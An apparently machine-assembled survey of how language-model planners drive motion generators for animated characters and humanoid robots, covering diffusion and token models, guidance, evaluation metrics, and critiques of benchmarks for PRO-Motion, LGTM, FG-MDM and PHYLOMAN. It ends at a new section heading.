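# Large Language Models as Planners for Human and Robot Motion

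## How a language model's plan steers a motion generator

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text, and its training text contains many accounts of how people cook, clean, dance and play sport. A motion generator is a neural network trained on movement that outputs a body's motion frame by frame. Since about 2022, researchers in animation and robotics have been connecting the two. The *planner*, which is either a language model or a vision-language model (one that also accepts images), turns a request such as "clear the table" into a plan. The *executor* then turns the plan into movement. It is a motion generator for an animated character and usually a *motor policy* for a robot, which is a learned controller that chooses the robot's actions from moment to moment.

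The main reason to combine a language model with a motion generator is that text is plentiful and motion data is scarce. A motion generator has to learn from recordings of movement paired with descriptions. HumanML3D, a standard dataset in the field, holds 14,616 motions, totalling 28.6 hours, and 44,970 descriptions. *T2M-GPT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that these descriptions use only 5,371 distinct words. *The Quest for Generalizable Motion Generation* (2025) attributes the shortage of motion data to the cost and labour of optical motion capture, in which cameras track an actor's body in a studio.

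Video has eased the shortage somewhat. In *Go to Zero* (2025), Fan, Lu and colleagues collected over 2,000 hours of motion by estimating body poses from web videos. *OpenT2M* (2026) reached about 2,800 hours, roughly a hundred times as much as HumanML3D. The quality is uneven because poses estimated from video jitter and slide. When the OpenT2M team had a simulated body try to follow each extracted motion, slightly more than 63% of the motions passed. To caption their clips, Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each one and a smaller language model rewrite each description 20 times. Language models therefore influence these generators through the training captions, before any planner is attached.

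Training a motion generator on less data seems to hurt how well the motion matches the text more than how good it looks. Zhang and colleagues trained their generator on fractions of HumanML3D and found that with 10% of the data, the motion could still look good but fail to match the description. A planner might help by translating an unfamiliar request into movements and phrases that the training data cover.

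### Inside a motion generator

A motion is a list of poses, one per frame. Each pose can give every joint's position in space or its rotation relative to its parent joint in the skeleton, such as the elbow relative to the shoulder. Islam, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multimodal Generative AI with Autoregressive LLMs for Human Motion Understanding and Generation* that positions are easy to interpret but miss details such as the twist of a limb. Rotations capture the twist, and Sui, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Human Interaction Motion Generation* that recent work favours them because they encode the skeleton's structure. HumanML3D stores both, along with velocities and other features, as 263 numbers per frame at 20 frames per second.

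Most generators belong to one of two families. The first is the *diffusion model*, which produces data by removing noise step by step. Tevet, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Human Motion Diffusion Model*, built one of the first for motion, usually called MDM. Training starts from a recorded motion $x_0$. The procedure picks a random step $t$ between 1 and 1,000 and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

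$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so late steps are almost pure noise. The network $G$ receives the noisy motion, the step number and a condition $c$, which is a numerical encoding of the description. Its task is to output the clean motion, and training minimises the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x_0 - G(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

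To generate something new, the sampler begins with pure noise, asks the network for its estimate of the clean motion, adds back slightly less noise than before, and repeats. Feeding in $c$ is called *conditioning*, and it is the point where a plan enters the generator. In MDM the whole description becomes a single vector from CLIP, a text encoder trained on captioned images. A six-step plan squeezed into one vector probably loses detail. Tencent's *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025) adds a separate vector for each word or word fragment, taken from a language model. (It also uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise towards data.)

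Conditioning alone often steers weakly, so nearly all of these systems strengthen it with *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the description is replaced by a blank, written $\varnothing$, for a random share of the examples (10% in MDM). The same network therefore learns to produce motion with and without text. At generation time the sampler runs it both ways and exaggerates the difference:

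$$G_s(x_t,t,c) = G(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(G(x_t,t,c) - G(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

With $s=0$ the text has no effect, with $s=1$ the result is the ordinary conditional prediction, and with $s>1$ the sampler extrapolates beyond it. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as $(1+w)$ times the conditional prediction minus $w$ times the unconditional one, so $w = s-1$. Larger values make the samples match the condition more closely but reduce their variety.

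The second family treats motion like text. Zhang and colleagues first train an encoder that compresses every four frames into one vector, then replace that vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 512. Each entry is a *motion token*, in effect a short fragment of movement, and a decoder turns a string of tokens back into frames. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts the tokens one after another:

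$$p(S \mid c) = \prod_{i} p(S_i \mid c, S_{<i})$$

Here $S_i$ is the $i$-th token and $S_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. A special End token stops the sequence, so the model sets the length of the motion, whereas MDM needs the length in advance. One weakness is that a bad early token becomes part of the input for every later one. Zhang and colleagues countered this by replacing some tokens with random ones during training, which raised their main text-matching score from 0.417 to 0.491. Tokens also lose fine detail. Fan and colleagues saw jitter in their reconstructed motions once the dataset became very large, and added a preprocessing step to reduce it. The advantage of tokens is that they fit directly into a language model. *MotionGPT* (2023), for example, models words and motion tokens together as one language.

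Researchers compare generators mainly by two measures, both of which depend on a separate network that places motions and descriptions in a shared space. *R-precision* measures how well motions match their text. The evaluator takes one generated motion and 32 descriptions, the right one and 31 random others, and ranks the descriptions by distance from the motion. Top-1 R-precision is the share of motions whose own description comes first, so chance gives about 3%. Real recordings score only about 51% on HumanML3D, because many descriptions are vague or alike. Scoring higher than the recordings does not show that a generator produces better motion than a human actor.

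*Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) asks whether generated motions as a group resemble real ones. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to each group, with means $\mu_r, \mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_g$ for real and generated motions, and computes

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower is better. FID never checks which motion belongs to which text, so a generator could ignore every plan and still score well. Neither measure says much about whether a real body could perform the motion. Jia, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, a system that drives a humanoid robot from text, varied the guidance scale and also scored how well each motion respected the robot's limits on joint angle, speed and acceleration (1 is perfect):

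| Guidance scale $s$ | Top-1 R-precision | FID | Motion safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.630 | 0.039 | 0.530 |
| 2.5 | 0.686 | 0.029 | 0.484 |
| 5.0 | 0.663 | 0.047 | 0.290 |

Moving from 1.0 to 2.5 improved both standard scores and made the motion somewhat less safe for the hardware. At 5.0 everything got worse than at 2.5. (These scores come from an evaluator that Jia and colleagues trained for robot motion, so they aren't comparable with HumanML3D scores from the usual one.)

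### What the planner adds, and how it gets lost

Write $r$ for the request, $z$ for a plan and $x$ for a motion. The full chain is then

$$p(x \mid r) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid r)\; p(x \mid z)$$

The probability of a motion given the request is a sum over all possible plans, each weighted by how likely the planner is to write it. The first factor belongs to the planner and the second to the executor. In practice, a system samples one plan and uses that. The formula assumes that the request reaches the executor only through the plan, so the executor never receives anything the planner leaves out.

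If the generator ignores its text, then $p(x \mid z) = p(x)$ for every plan $z$, and this factor comes out of the sum. The remaining terms add up to 1, so $p(x \mid r) = p(x)$, and even a perfect planner would make no difference. Guidance doesn't help either, because the conditional and unconditional predictions are equal, so multiplying their difference by any $s$ gives zero.

A more common problem is a plan whose wording or movement is missing from the training data. The generator still outputs a motion, but nothing in its training linked that motion to those words. Standard benchmarks partly hide this problem. *OpenT2M* found that 10.62% of the validation descriptions in HumanML3D also appear word for word in its training set. On a new test of 12,000 held-out motions, MDM trained on HumanML3D got an FID of 51.3 and a top-1 R-precision of 6.5%, about twice chance, against 31.6% for the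 real recordings. Trained on the larger OpenT2M data, the same model got an FID of 8.2 and an R-precision of 19.4%. The new test differs from HumanML3D in its movements as well as its wording, and it seems to come from the same curation process as the OpenT2M training data, which probably favors the model trained on that data. Even so, a score of 6.5% suggests that a generator trained on HumanML3D alone will fail to follow many sensible plans.

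The obvious remedy is to have the planner write in the style of the generator's training captions. In an early example, *FG-MDM* (2023) conditioned a motion diffusion model on descriptions refined by ChatGPT, and *PRO-Motion* has a language model describe a series of poses. *HY-Motion 1.0* trains a language model specifically to rewrite requests. It starts with the real captions in its dataset, uses another model to invent the casual and often vague requests a user might type, and trains the rewriter to recover the caption and the clip's duration from them. A stronger model then grades the rewrites for faithfulness and the durations for plausibility, and further training rewards good grades. A language model is a sensible choice for predicting duration, because ordinary text contains a lot of information about how long activities take. But the evaluation doesn't test the system without the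 rewriter, so the rewriter's contribution is unknown. *OpenT2M* provides a small hint that rewriting helps, since turning HumanML3D's captions into cleaner commands raised top-1 R-precision from 0.520 to 0.533. The gain is modest, but those captions were already in the style the generator was trained on and had little room to improve.

Many planners also write out intermediate reasoning, called *chain-of-thought*, before they give the plan. A language model produces text one piece at a time, using everything written so far as input, so its earlier conclusions can inform what follows. For example, a planner asked to clear a table might begin by writing that the glasses are on top of the plates and so have to move first. The HY-Motion rewriter does a minimal version of this by writing the detailed caption before the duration, so that it can base its duration estimate on the caption. Writing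 out reasoning takes time, which matters more for a robot than for an animation, and the resulting plan may not agree with the reasoning.

### One request from words to frames

Take an invented request: "walk to the window, look out, wave."

The planner returns a length of six seconds and the caption "a person walks forward four steps, stops, turns their head from left to right, then raises the right hand and waves". It has filled in details the request left open, including the number of steps, the movements that show someone looking out of a window, and which hand to use. It has also left out the window. MDM receives only text, so it generates the motion without a room or a window. If the window is five metres away, the figure stops short of it and waves there. *Grounding* means tying the words of a plan to objects that are present and actions the body can perform. A planner without a camera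 or a map can only guess at these connections.

CLIP now turns the caption into the condition $c$. The generator in this example uses the settings that *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) used with a 50-step version of MDM, which are 120 frames for six seconds and a guidance scale of 2.5. The sampler fills a grid of 120 frames by 263 numbers with random noise, 31,560 numbers in all. At each of the 50 steps, it runs the network once with the caption and once without. Partway through, for example, the network might put the right wrist in frame 100 at a height of 1.0 metres without the caption and 1.3 metres with it. Guidance then raises the wrist to $1.0 + 2.5 \times 0.3 = 1.75$ metres in the estimate. The sampler adds back a little less noise than before and continues. After the last step, the grid holds 120 poses, which animation software can apply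 to a character.

A token-based generator would take the same caption and predict 30 tokens followed by End, and its decoder would expand those into the same 120 frames. If the planner had written three separate captions, the system would have needed to join three clips. *OpenT2M* reports that simply interpolating between clips can produce physically implausible transitions.

A robot needs another stage, because a generated motion describes movement without accounting for balance or motor strength. ECHO's generator outputs the robot's motion directly, as 38 numbers per frame: 29 joint angles, two numbers for the body's horizontal velocity, one for its height and six for its orientation. At 50 frames per second, a six-second motion has 300 frames. The generator runs on a remote server, takes ten denoising steps and finishes in about one second. A *tracking controller* on the robot then follows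 the generated motion. The controller is a policy trained by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for staying close to the reference motion and penalties for faults such as excessive torque and hard landings. Many times a second, it reads the robot's joints and balance sensors and outputs new target angles.

Jia and colleagues report 80 successes in 80 trials on a real robot, but none of the four commands tested (punching, waving, strumming a guitar and playing the violin) requires the robot to go anywhere. The robot's joints stayed within about 2 to 3 centimetres of the reference when measured relative to its own body, but the average error measured in the room ranged from 7 centimetres to 29 for the punch. That much drift doesn't ruin a wave, but it might ruin a walk to a particular window. The controller has no camera, so it could keep the robot upright and still take it to the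 wrong place.

The main alternative is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually make one by further training a vision-language model on recorded robot trajectories. VLAs also differ in whether they use tokens or diffusion. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) outputs actions as tokens, dividing each dimension of movement into 256 bins, while π0 (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, outputs continuous movements up to 50 times a second. A VLA given the instruction "walk to the window" can at least use its camera images to locate the window. A planner may still give it one step at a time.

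### How errors compound

For a robot, the usual measure is the *success rate*, the share of trials in which the whole task succeeds. This rate depends on how success is defined. ECHO requires the robot to complete the behaviour without losing balance, falling or exceeding its torque limits. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) has an OpenAI model control several robots. Its trials on a wheeled robot use a stricter rule, under which a task fails unless fresh camera images confirm the physical outcome within an hour. Other measures mean little without the success rate. In *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026), the planner with the fewest collisions on an obstacle course rarely got past the obstacle and finished only 1 route in 15.

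A *progress score* gives partial credit, typically the share of a task's steps or subgoals that the robot completes. If the task is to walk to the window, look out and wave, a robot that does the first two steps but never waves has failed the task, with a progress score of two thirds. There is no standard way to divide a task into steps, so progress scores from different experiments are hard to compare.

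Now consider a task of six steps. Suppose the planner gets each step right 98% of the time and the executor carries out a correct step 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability $0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.931$. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$0.931^6 \approx 0.65$$

Two components that each seem reliable can, when combined, fail on about one task in three. If the robot stops at its first error, the average progress score is about 78%, higher than the success rate of about two-thirds because it gives credit for steps completed before the error.

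*Closed-loop planning* can rescue such a system by using observations made during execution to revise the plan. An open-loop planner writes its plan once and never revises it. Two early robot systems from 2022 were intermediate steps between these approaches. SayCan chose each next step from skills the robot could plausibly carry out, and Inner Monologue added reports of what had happened. An *orchestrator* is a planner that watches execution, decides when a step is done and changes the plan accordingly. This planning loop is separate from the one inside a tracking controller, which corrects the body many times a second to keep it on the reference motion, even when that motion is a poor choice.

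Let the system retry each failed step once, planning and executing it afresh, and suppose it always notices a failure. A step now fails only if both attempts do, which has probability $0.069^2 \approx 0.005$, and the task succeeds with probability

$$(1 - 0.069^2)^6 \approx 0.97$$

That is a large improvement for one retry, but neither assumption behind it is realistic. Errors are rarely independent. A gripper too small for a handle will still be too small the second time, and if every failure were of that kind, the retry would add nothing and success would stay at 65%. If the retry repeats only the movement, it can't fix a bad plan, and success is about 87%. Failures also change the world, so a cup knocked onto its side is harder to pick up and a broken one can't be picked up. Correlation between errors sometimes raises the success rate. If all the planning errors came from misreading the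 request, with a 2% chance of that per task, success without a retry would be about 72% instead of 65%.

Perfect failure detection is, if anything, even less realistic. The planner has to judge from images or sensor readings whether the drawer is shut or the object is in the hand. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested a much newer model than SayCan's in six domains and still found a gap between choosing useful actions and reliably producing and verifying their effects. If the system notices only half of its failures and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the 97% drops to about 80%. False alarms make the robot repeat steps that had already worked, which may undo them.

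## Benchmark tests of plans written in words

Most animation systems with a planner are open-loop. The planner writes a *text plan* (a plan in words), and the motion generator turns it into movement without sending feedback to the planner. Researchers usually test these systems on *open-vocabulary motion generation*, which is producing motion from descriptions unlike those in the training data. Systems with a planner tend to score better than systems without one, but the scores don't show why. The language model might be working out what the body should do, or it might only be rewording the request in phrases similar to those in the generator's training data.

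### A plan made of eight poses

PRO-Motion, an early example of the method, plans motion as a series of key poses. In *Plan, Posture and Go*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2023) reasoned that individual poses vary much less than whole motions. GPT-3.5 describes the key poses, one diffusion model generates them from the descriptions, and another connects them and predicts how the body travels.

The prompt asks GPT-3.5 for eight pose descriptions, one for every two seconds of movement, with only small differences between neighbours. Five rules set the vocabulary:

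- **Bending:** each knee and elbow gets one of six grades, from "straight" to "completely bent".
- **Distance:** pairs such as the two hands are "close", "shoulder width apart", "spread apart" or "wide apart".
- **Relative position:** one body part is in front of or behind another, above or below it, or to its left or right.
- **Orientation:** a thigh, forearm or other segment is vertical or horizontal.
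- **Ground contact:** the description mentions any knee or foot that is on the ground.

These few words combine into many poses. The bending rule alone allows 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Liu and colleagues argue that the pose model can learn from a fairly small dataset because unfamiliar poses are made of familiar parts. But none of the rules covers which way the head faces, so GPT-3.5 would have to go beyond them to plan for someone to look out of the window. Waving is also difficult, because the hand swings back and forth too fast to capture with one pose every two seconds.

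The pose model starts from random noise, so it can produce several different candidates for the same description. Picking the best match for each description separately could give a sequence that lurches from one pose to the next. PRO-Motion instead chooses all eight poses together. Let $d_i$ be the $i$-th description and $p^i_j$ the $j$-th candidate pose for it. A text encoder $\Phi$ and a pose encoder $\Theta$ turn descriptions and poses into vectors of length 1, so the dot product of two vectors measures how similar they are. The *emission* term scores how well a candidate fits its description:

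$$E^i_j = \frac{\exp\left(\Phi(d_i)^\top \Theta(p^i_j)\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(\Phi(d_i)^\top \Theta(p^i_l)\right)}$$

The *transition* term scores how well it follows from candidate $j$ for the previous pose:

$$A^i_{jk} = \frac{\exp\left(\Theta(p^{i-1}_j)^\top \Theta(p^i_k)\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(\Theta(p^{i-1}_j)^\top \Theta(p^i_l)\right)}$$

If $g_i$ is the candidate chosen for pose $i$, the system looks for the sequence that maximises

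$$E^1_{g_1}\prod_{i=2}^{8} E^i_{g_i}\,A^i_{g_{i-1}g_i}$$

With ten candidates per pose, there would be 100 million sequences to compare. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for this kind of problem, keeps only the best sequence ending at each candidate, so it evaluates only 7 × 10 × 10 = 700 transitions.

Suppose the search has chosen the seventh pose and two candidates remain for the eighth. The first has a similarity of 0.8 to its description and 0.5 to the seventh pose. For the second, these similarities are 0.7 and 0.9. The denominators are the same for both, so the search compares $e^{1.3}$ with $e^{1.6}$ and selects the second candidate, even though it fits the description less well. This keeps the motion smooth, but it may soften movements that should be abrupt, such as a kick.

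The eight chosen poses do not include the body's location in the room or its heading. The last diffusion model is conditioned on these poses and generates the frames between them, along with the body's travel and rotation. It never receives the request or the descriptions, so it has to infer the travel and rotation from the poses alone. For example, if the left foot is forward in one pose and the right foot in the next, the body has probably moved forward. However, walking across a room and marching on the spot could look much the same in eight poses.

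### How PRO-Motion scored

The version that Liu and colleagues presented at the ECCV conference in 2024 has two test sets, both from Motion-X, a large motion dataset. For one, the team used a language model to measure how similar each description was to the text in HumanML3D and discarded those that scored above 0.45, which left 368 pairs of descriptions and motions. The other set consists of kungfu movements.

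MDM, the diffusion model from the previous section, was one baseline. The other four use CLIP. MotionCLIP aligns motions with CLIP's text and images, and OOHMG generates poses from CLIP's image features. AvatarCLIP and a simpler "codebook" baseline match the text to stored poses. In the table, R@10 is the percentage of motions whose own description ranks among the ten closest, and median rank is the typical position of that description (lower is better).

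| System | R@10, 368 pairs | Median rank | FID | R@10, kungfu | Median rank | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-Motion | 20.25 | 26.1 | 1.49 | 20.31 | 31.0 | 4.12 |
| MDM | 17.81 | 31.2 | 3.50 | 12.50 | 37.5 | 12.06 |
| MotionCLIP | 16.25 | 28.9 | 2.23 | 15.62 | 32.5 | 17.41 |
| Codebook | 15.62 | 32.8 | 4.08 | 10.94 | 37.5 | 2.52 |
| AvatarCLIP | 15.31 | 32.6 | 4.18 | 15.62 | 32.5 | 1.97 |
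| OOHMG | 15.62 | 29.8 | 3.98 | 14.06 | 32.5 | 4.90 |

PRO-Motion has the best text-matching scores on both sets, but they are low in absolute terms. Every R@10 score on the kungfu set is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the test ranked 64 descriptions for each motion. Chance would then give an R@10 of 15.6% and a median rank of 32.5, and three baselines have exactly that median rank.

The same pattern suggests that the kungfu scores come from only 64 motions, although *FG-MDM* reports 1,040 in that part of Motion-X. If so, PRO-Motion placed the right description in the top ten for 13 motions, where chance would give about 10. A system that ignored its text would do at least that well roughly one time in five. On the 368 pairs, PRO-Motion's margin over chance is about the same size but is based on more motions, so it is more likely to be real. Its lead over MDM there is only 2.4 percentage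 points, or about nine motions.

The comparison also has no scores for real recordings. If recordings of real kungfu scored near chance too, the evaluator would be inaccurate, and readers could learn little about any of the systems from the table.

FID gives a clearer result on the 368 pairs, where PRO-Motion scores 1.49, well ahead of MotionCLIP's 2.23 and MDM's 3.50. But on kungfu, both AvatarCLIP and the codebook baseline beat it. Since FID ignores which motion belongs to which text, AvatarCLIP's motions could resemble kungfu as a group while matching their individual descriptions no better than chance. PRO-Motion also has the largest average change from one frame to the next on both sets, more than ten times MDM's on the 368 pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that a very low value means the body hardly moves. A high value could mean livelier or jerkier motion, and again a score for real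 recordings would help show which.

Liu and colleagues ran ablations on the two diffusion models. They compared their pose model with an earlier one from PoseScript, a dataset of still poses with written descriptions. Their model's FID was 0.24, against 0.48 for the earlier model, on automatically written captions, and 0.31 against 0.48 on captions written by people. They also compared the model that adds travel with a version that first summarises the key poses using an existing motion encoder. Errors in body pose fell by 30%, but errors in the position of the root joint, which determines where the figure ends up, fell by only 5%.

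None of these experiments removes GPT-3.5 or replaces it with another planner, so they are evidence that the executor is well built but don't measure the planner's contribution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 sometimes writes poor scripts. They also show a failure on "Lift left leg and walk forward", in which the figure's feet slide along the ground. They attribute this failure to the system's motion representation, which doesn't handle foot contact well.

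### Instructions for each part of the body

PRO-Motion divides a movement by time, while several other systems divide it by body part, mainly to fix a different problem. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LGTM*, observe that a generator given "a man kicks something with his left leg" may produce a kick with the right leg. They blame the single text vector shared by all body parts and CLIP, which gives similar vectors to many different descriptions of movement.

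LGTM has ChatGPT split the description into six short texts, for the head, the torso and each arm and leg. A separate encoder then processes each part. The encoder for the right leg receives only the right leg's text and movement, so an instruction meant for the left leg can't affect it. But parts that move independently won't look like one person, so a further network adjusts them together, using the full original description.

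In one of LGTM's own examples, the plan loses the direction of a bend and the order of the actions. The request is for a person who waves the right hand, then bends slightly down to the right, and takes a few steps forward. The language model assigns "waves hand" to the right arm, "slightly bends down" to the torso, and "takes a few steps forward" to both legs. The final network still receives the full sentence and may restore the missing details. But the language model here only assigns actions to body parts, and the generator has to determine their timing.

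*FG-MDM* uses a similar division for a reason closer to PRO-Motion's. A whole movement may be new to the generator even when the movement of each body part is familiar. For example, "A person walks depressingly" might be missing from the training data, but the data may well include arms that hang heavily and legs that take slow, short steps. The prompt to ChatGPT-3.5 lists the body parts and gives four worked examples. *FG-MDM* used this prompt to rewrite every description in HumanML3D and 6,353 in the smaller KIT dataset, a step the paper calls paraphrasing, and trained the generator on the results. The generator's training text therefore necessarily matches the planner's style.

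The baselines in *FG-MDM* do much worse on a dataset they were not trained on, which is the problem the paper aims to solve. On HumanML3D, MDM has an FID of 0.54 and T2M-GPT, the token-based generator from the previous section, has 0.12. On the unseen dataset, HuMMan, which has 744 motions, their FIDs rise to 13.4 and 9.6.

*AMD* (2023) applies the idea of matching familiar data most literally. It also breaks the request into instructions for parts of the body, then searches a database for texts similar to those instructions. The motion stored with a matching text guides one diffusion model, another works from the original request, and a further module balances the two results.

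Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) continued the work on fine-grained text with help from language models in *Fg-T2M++*. Two other systems use different wordings. One, presented at WACV 2024, is also called MotionGPT but is separate from the 2023 model that treats motion as a language. It uses GPT-3 to supply low-level action labels, which are closer to names of simple movements than to full descriptions. The other, ACMo (2025), uses its planner to rewrite the request in the phrasing of the training set, much as HY-Motion's rewriter does, and the benefit of this can be explained without calling it planning.

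### From a goal to a long behaviour

Many test descriptions already list the movements. One of PRO-Motion's examples, "bury one's head and cry, and finally crouched down", is almost a plan itself. A benchmark made of such descriptions can test whether a planner translates them well, but it gives the planner few decisions to make.

*PHYLOMAN* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets a task called *generative behavior control*, which requires more of the planner. The requests describe a goal or an activity, such as a mechanic changing a bicycle tyre in a garage, but not the steps. The system has to produce a long, continuous motion that suits the goal and that a simulated body can physically perform.

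The planner first writes a short summary and a description of the behaviour, a simple form of chain-of-thought. It then turns the description into a sequence

$$(p_0, a_0, p_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}, p_n)$$

in which each $p_i$ describes a key pose and each $a_i$ describes the movement to the next one. The prompts, which the team printed in a 2025 preprint, *From Motion to Behavior*, describe key poses with nearly the same vocabulary as PRO-Motion. The main addition is the text for the transitions, which includes direction, speed and size of movement. In PRO-Motion, by contrast, no words reach the model that fills in the frames.

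A pose model decodes all the key poses at once. A diffusion model then generates each transition from the starting pose, the transition text and an encoding of the next pose's description. It can generate all the transitions in parallel, so an error in one doesn't carry over into the next, as it can with motion tokens. A tracking controller then makes a simulated humanoid follow the motion without any outside force to hold it up.

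To train and test the system, the team built GBC-100K, a dataset of about 124,000 motions estimated from video, totalling 250 hours. GPT-4o wrote the annotations, which average 51 words, compared with 12 in HumanML3D. People checked a subset of 10,000 motions.

For the main test, GPT-4o wrote 1,000 behaviour descriptions, and the system generated 1,024 frames for each. At HumanML3D's 20 frames per second, that would be 51 seconds, which is long for this field but shorter than the several minutes in the task's definition. Physical error in the table below is the sum of how far the body sinks into the floor, how far it floats above the floor and how far its feet slide.

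| Version | "Success rate" | Physical error |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.821 | 0.093 |
| No tracking controller | 0.762 | 0.235 |
| Pose model replaced by rules | 0.452 | 0.101 |
| MoMask, an existing generator | 0.328 | 0.224 |
| T2M-GPT | 0.179 | 0.131 |
| Planner replaced by rules | 0.118 | 0.141 |
| No planner | 0.067 | 1.031 |

The success rate in the 2025 preprint is based on human ratings. Twenty people from the team's own institution each rated ten samples per method, drawn from a pool of 100. Half of the score is for completing the necessary steps, and the other half averages eight ratings from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluidity, coordination and match with the text. A result of 0.821 therefore means that the raters liked the motions, not that the system completed 82% of tasks. By this measure, the planner appears to matter more than anything else in the system. Removing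 it lowers the score by 0.75, compared with 0.06 for removing the controller.

The lowest possible score is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 8/40 = 0.1$, for a motion that completes no steps and gets the lowest rating on all eight qualities. The version without a planner scored 0.067, which the published formula alone can't produce. Perhaps some runs produced nothing and were counted as zero.

The text of the 2026 paper gives the same success rate with and without the controller, but its table lists 0.821 and 0.762. The paper also introduces a new diffusion model for the transitions, yet its ablation scores are identical to those in the 2025 preprint, and the text says the best result came from an older motion generator, CondMDI. The scores therefore seem to describe the earlier system, and they don't show what the new diffusion model adds.

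The team shows successful examples of martial arts, gym training and dance. In the failed example, swimming, the body lost its balance during fast transitions and performed actions in an inconsistent order. The paper also lists limited interaction with scenes as a weakness of the training data, which is a serious restriction for a task like changing a tyre. If the motion contains no wheel, the raters can judge only whether the figure mimes the job convincingly, so a plan that removes the tyre before loosening the wheel might pass.

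### Planning or paraphrase

A motion generator may fail on "experiencing a profound sense of joy" but succeed when a language model rewrites it as "a person jumps up and down and raises both arms". The language model has chosen the movement, because the request didn't mention jumping. Replacing "perambulates" with "walks" can also help the generator, but it involves no decision about movement. Most of the systems above do some of both, and a single score can't separate the two effects.

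It matters whether a planner helps mostly by paraphrasing or by supplying missing steps, because the benefit of paraphrasing should shrink as generators learn from larger datasets with more varied captions, such as the reworded ones that Fan and colleagues used. A larger vocabulary won't replace a planner that supplies missing steps, and such a planner should become more useful as tasks get longer.

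A good experiment would change only the text given to the generator. It would compare the raw request, a rewording that matches the style of the training captions but adds no steps, and a full plan in that style. The improvement from the raw request to the rewording would measure the effect of paraphrasing, and any further improvement from the full plan would measure the effect of planning. Shuffling the plan's steps would also help, because an unchanged score would show that the generator or the evaluator is insensitive to their order.

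PRO-Motion has no such comparison. Its test set of 368 pairs makes the problem worse because the team selected it for unfamiliar wording. The movements might be common in the training data under different descriptions, and a good paraphrase would then be enough. The planner's prompt includes sample descriptions from PoseScript, and the pose model and the encoders that choose among poses were also trained on PoseScript's captions. GPT-3.5 is thus copying the style that the rest of the system was trained on. The results are weaker on kungfu, where the movements themselves are more likely to be new. This pattern fits paraphrase somewhat better than planning, although 64 motions would be too few to settle the question.

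Comparing LGTM or FG-MDM with older generators doesn't show whether the language model's wording helps either. Both systems changed the network along with the text, adding separate inputs for each part of the body. An improvement could come from the wording, the new inputs or the combination.

PHYLOMAN comes closest, because Zhang, Tang and colleagues removed the planner in one comparison and replaced it in another, but both comparisons favor the full system. The pose model learned from descriptions of bent elbows and vertical thighs. Without a planner, it presumably has to work from something like "a mechanic changes a tire", which doesn't describe a pose. The low score therefore shows that the rest of the system can't interpret a raw request, and a simple translator might have fixed much of that. The rule-based replacement is a weak baseline for a language model. It matches requests to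 templates, using a method from a 1994 animation system. Its motions were far less varied than the full system's, with a diversity score of 19 against 110, so it probably produced similar plans for many different goals.

The comparison of language models within PHYLOMAN is more informative:

| Planner | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on GBC-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.653 | 0.806 |
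| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.702 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4o | 0.807 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.778 | not tested |

Fine-tuning raised DeepSeek-V3 from the lowest score to nearly the highest. Zhang, Tang and colleagues credit the realistic behaviour in internet videos, from which the planner can learn how activities unfold. That may be part of the reason, but DeepSeek-V3's earlier training must already have included a great deal of text about ordinary activities, and fine-tuning also taught it the dataset's format and phrasing. GPT-4o did almost as well as the best fine-tuned model without any extra training, but it also wrote the dataset's annotations and the 1,000 test descriptions, so the phrasing was already its own. From this evidence, I would guess that phrasing explains a good part of the differences between planners. It can't explain all of them, because a request to repair a car leaves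 the planner to choose the steps.

Even a well-designed ablation needs a measure that detects planning errors, and the usual measures miss several kinds. R-precision, for example, tests whether a motion is closer to its own text than to 31 others. If the text describes a figure walking and then waving, a motion with those steps reversed is still closer to it than to unrelated texts about cartwheels or sitting down. A plan with its steps in the wrong order can therefore get a perfect score. A kick with the wrong leg could go undetected for the same reason.

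Evaluation also misses some errors when the generator and the evaluator share data. PHYLOMAN trained the two on different clips, so the evaluator can't simply recognise motions it has seen. But both sets of clips have the same style of caption and the same method of estimating poses from video. If that method makes feet slide, FID won't penalise a generator for reproducing the sliding, because the clips treated as real contain it too. An evaluator can also favour motions that are typical for a phrase over ones that are correct but unusual. In PHYLOMAN's tests on HumanML3D, the generator MotionCLR reached a top-1 R-precision of 0.542, above the 0.511 for real recordings.

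Harder alternatives would fix some of this with little extra work. The evaluator could compare the right description with copies that swap left and right, reverse two steps or leave one out, instead of with 31 random descriptions. Real recordings would have to pass this test first, to show that the evaluator can tell the difference. If a planner then improved the scores, it would be contributing more than familiar wording.

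## Benchmark tests of plans written as coordinates, symbols or motion tokens

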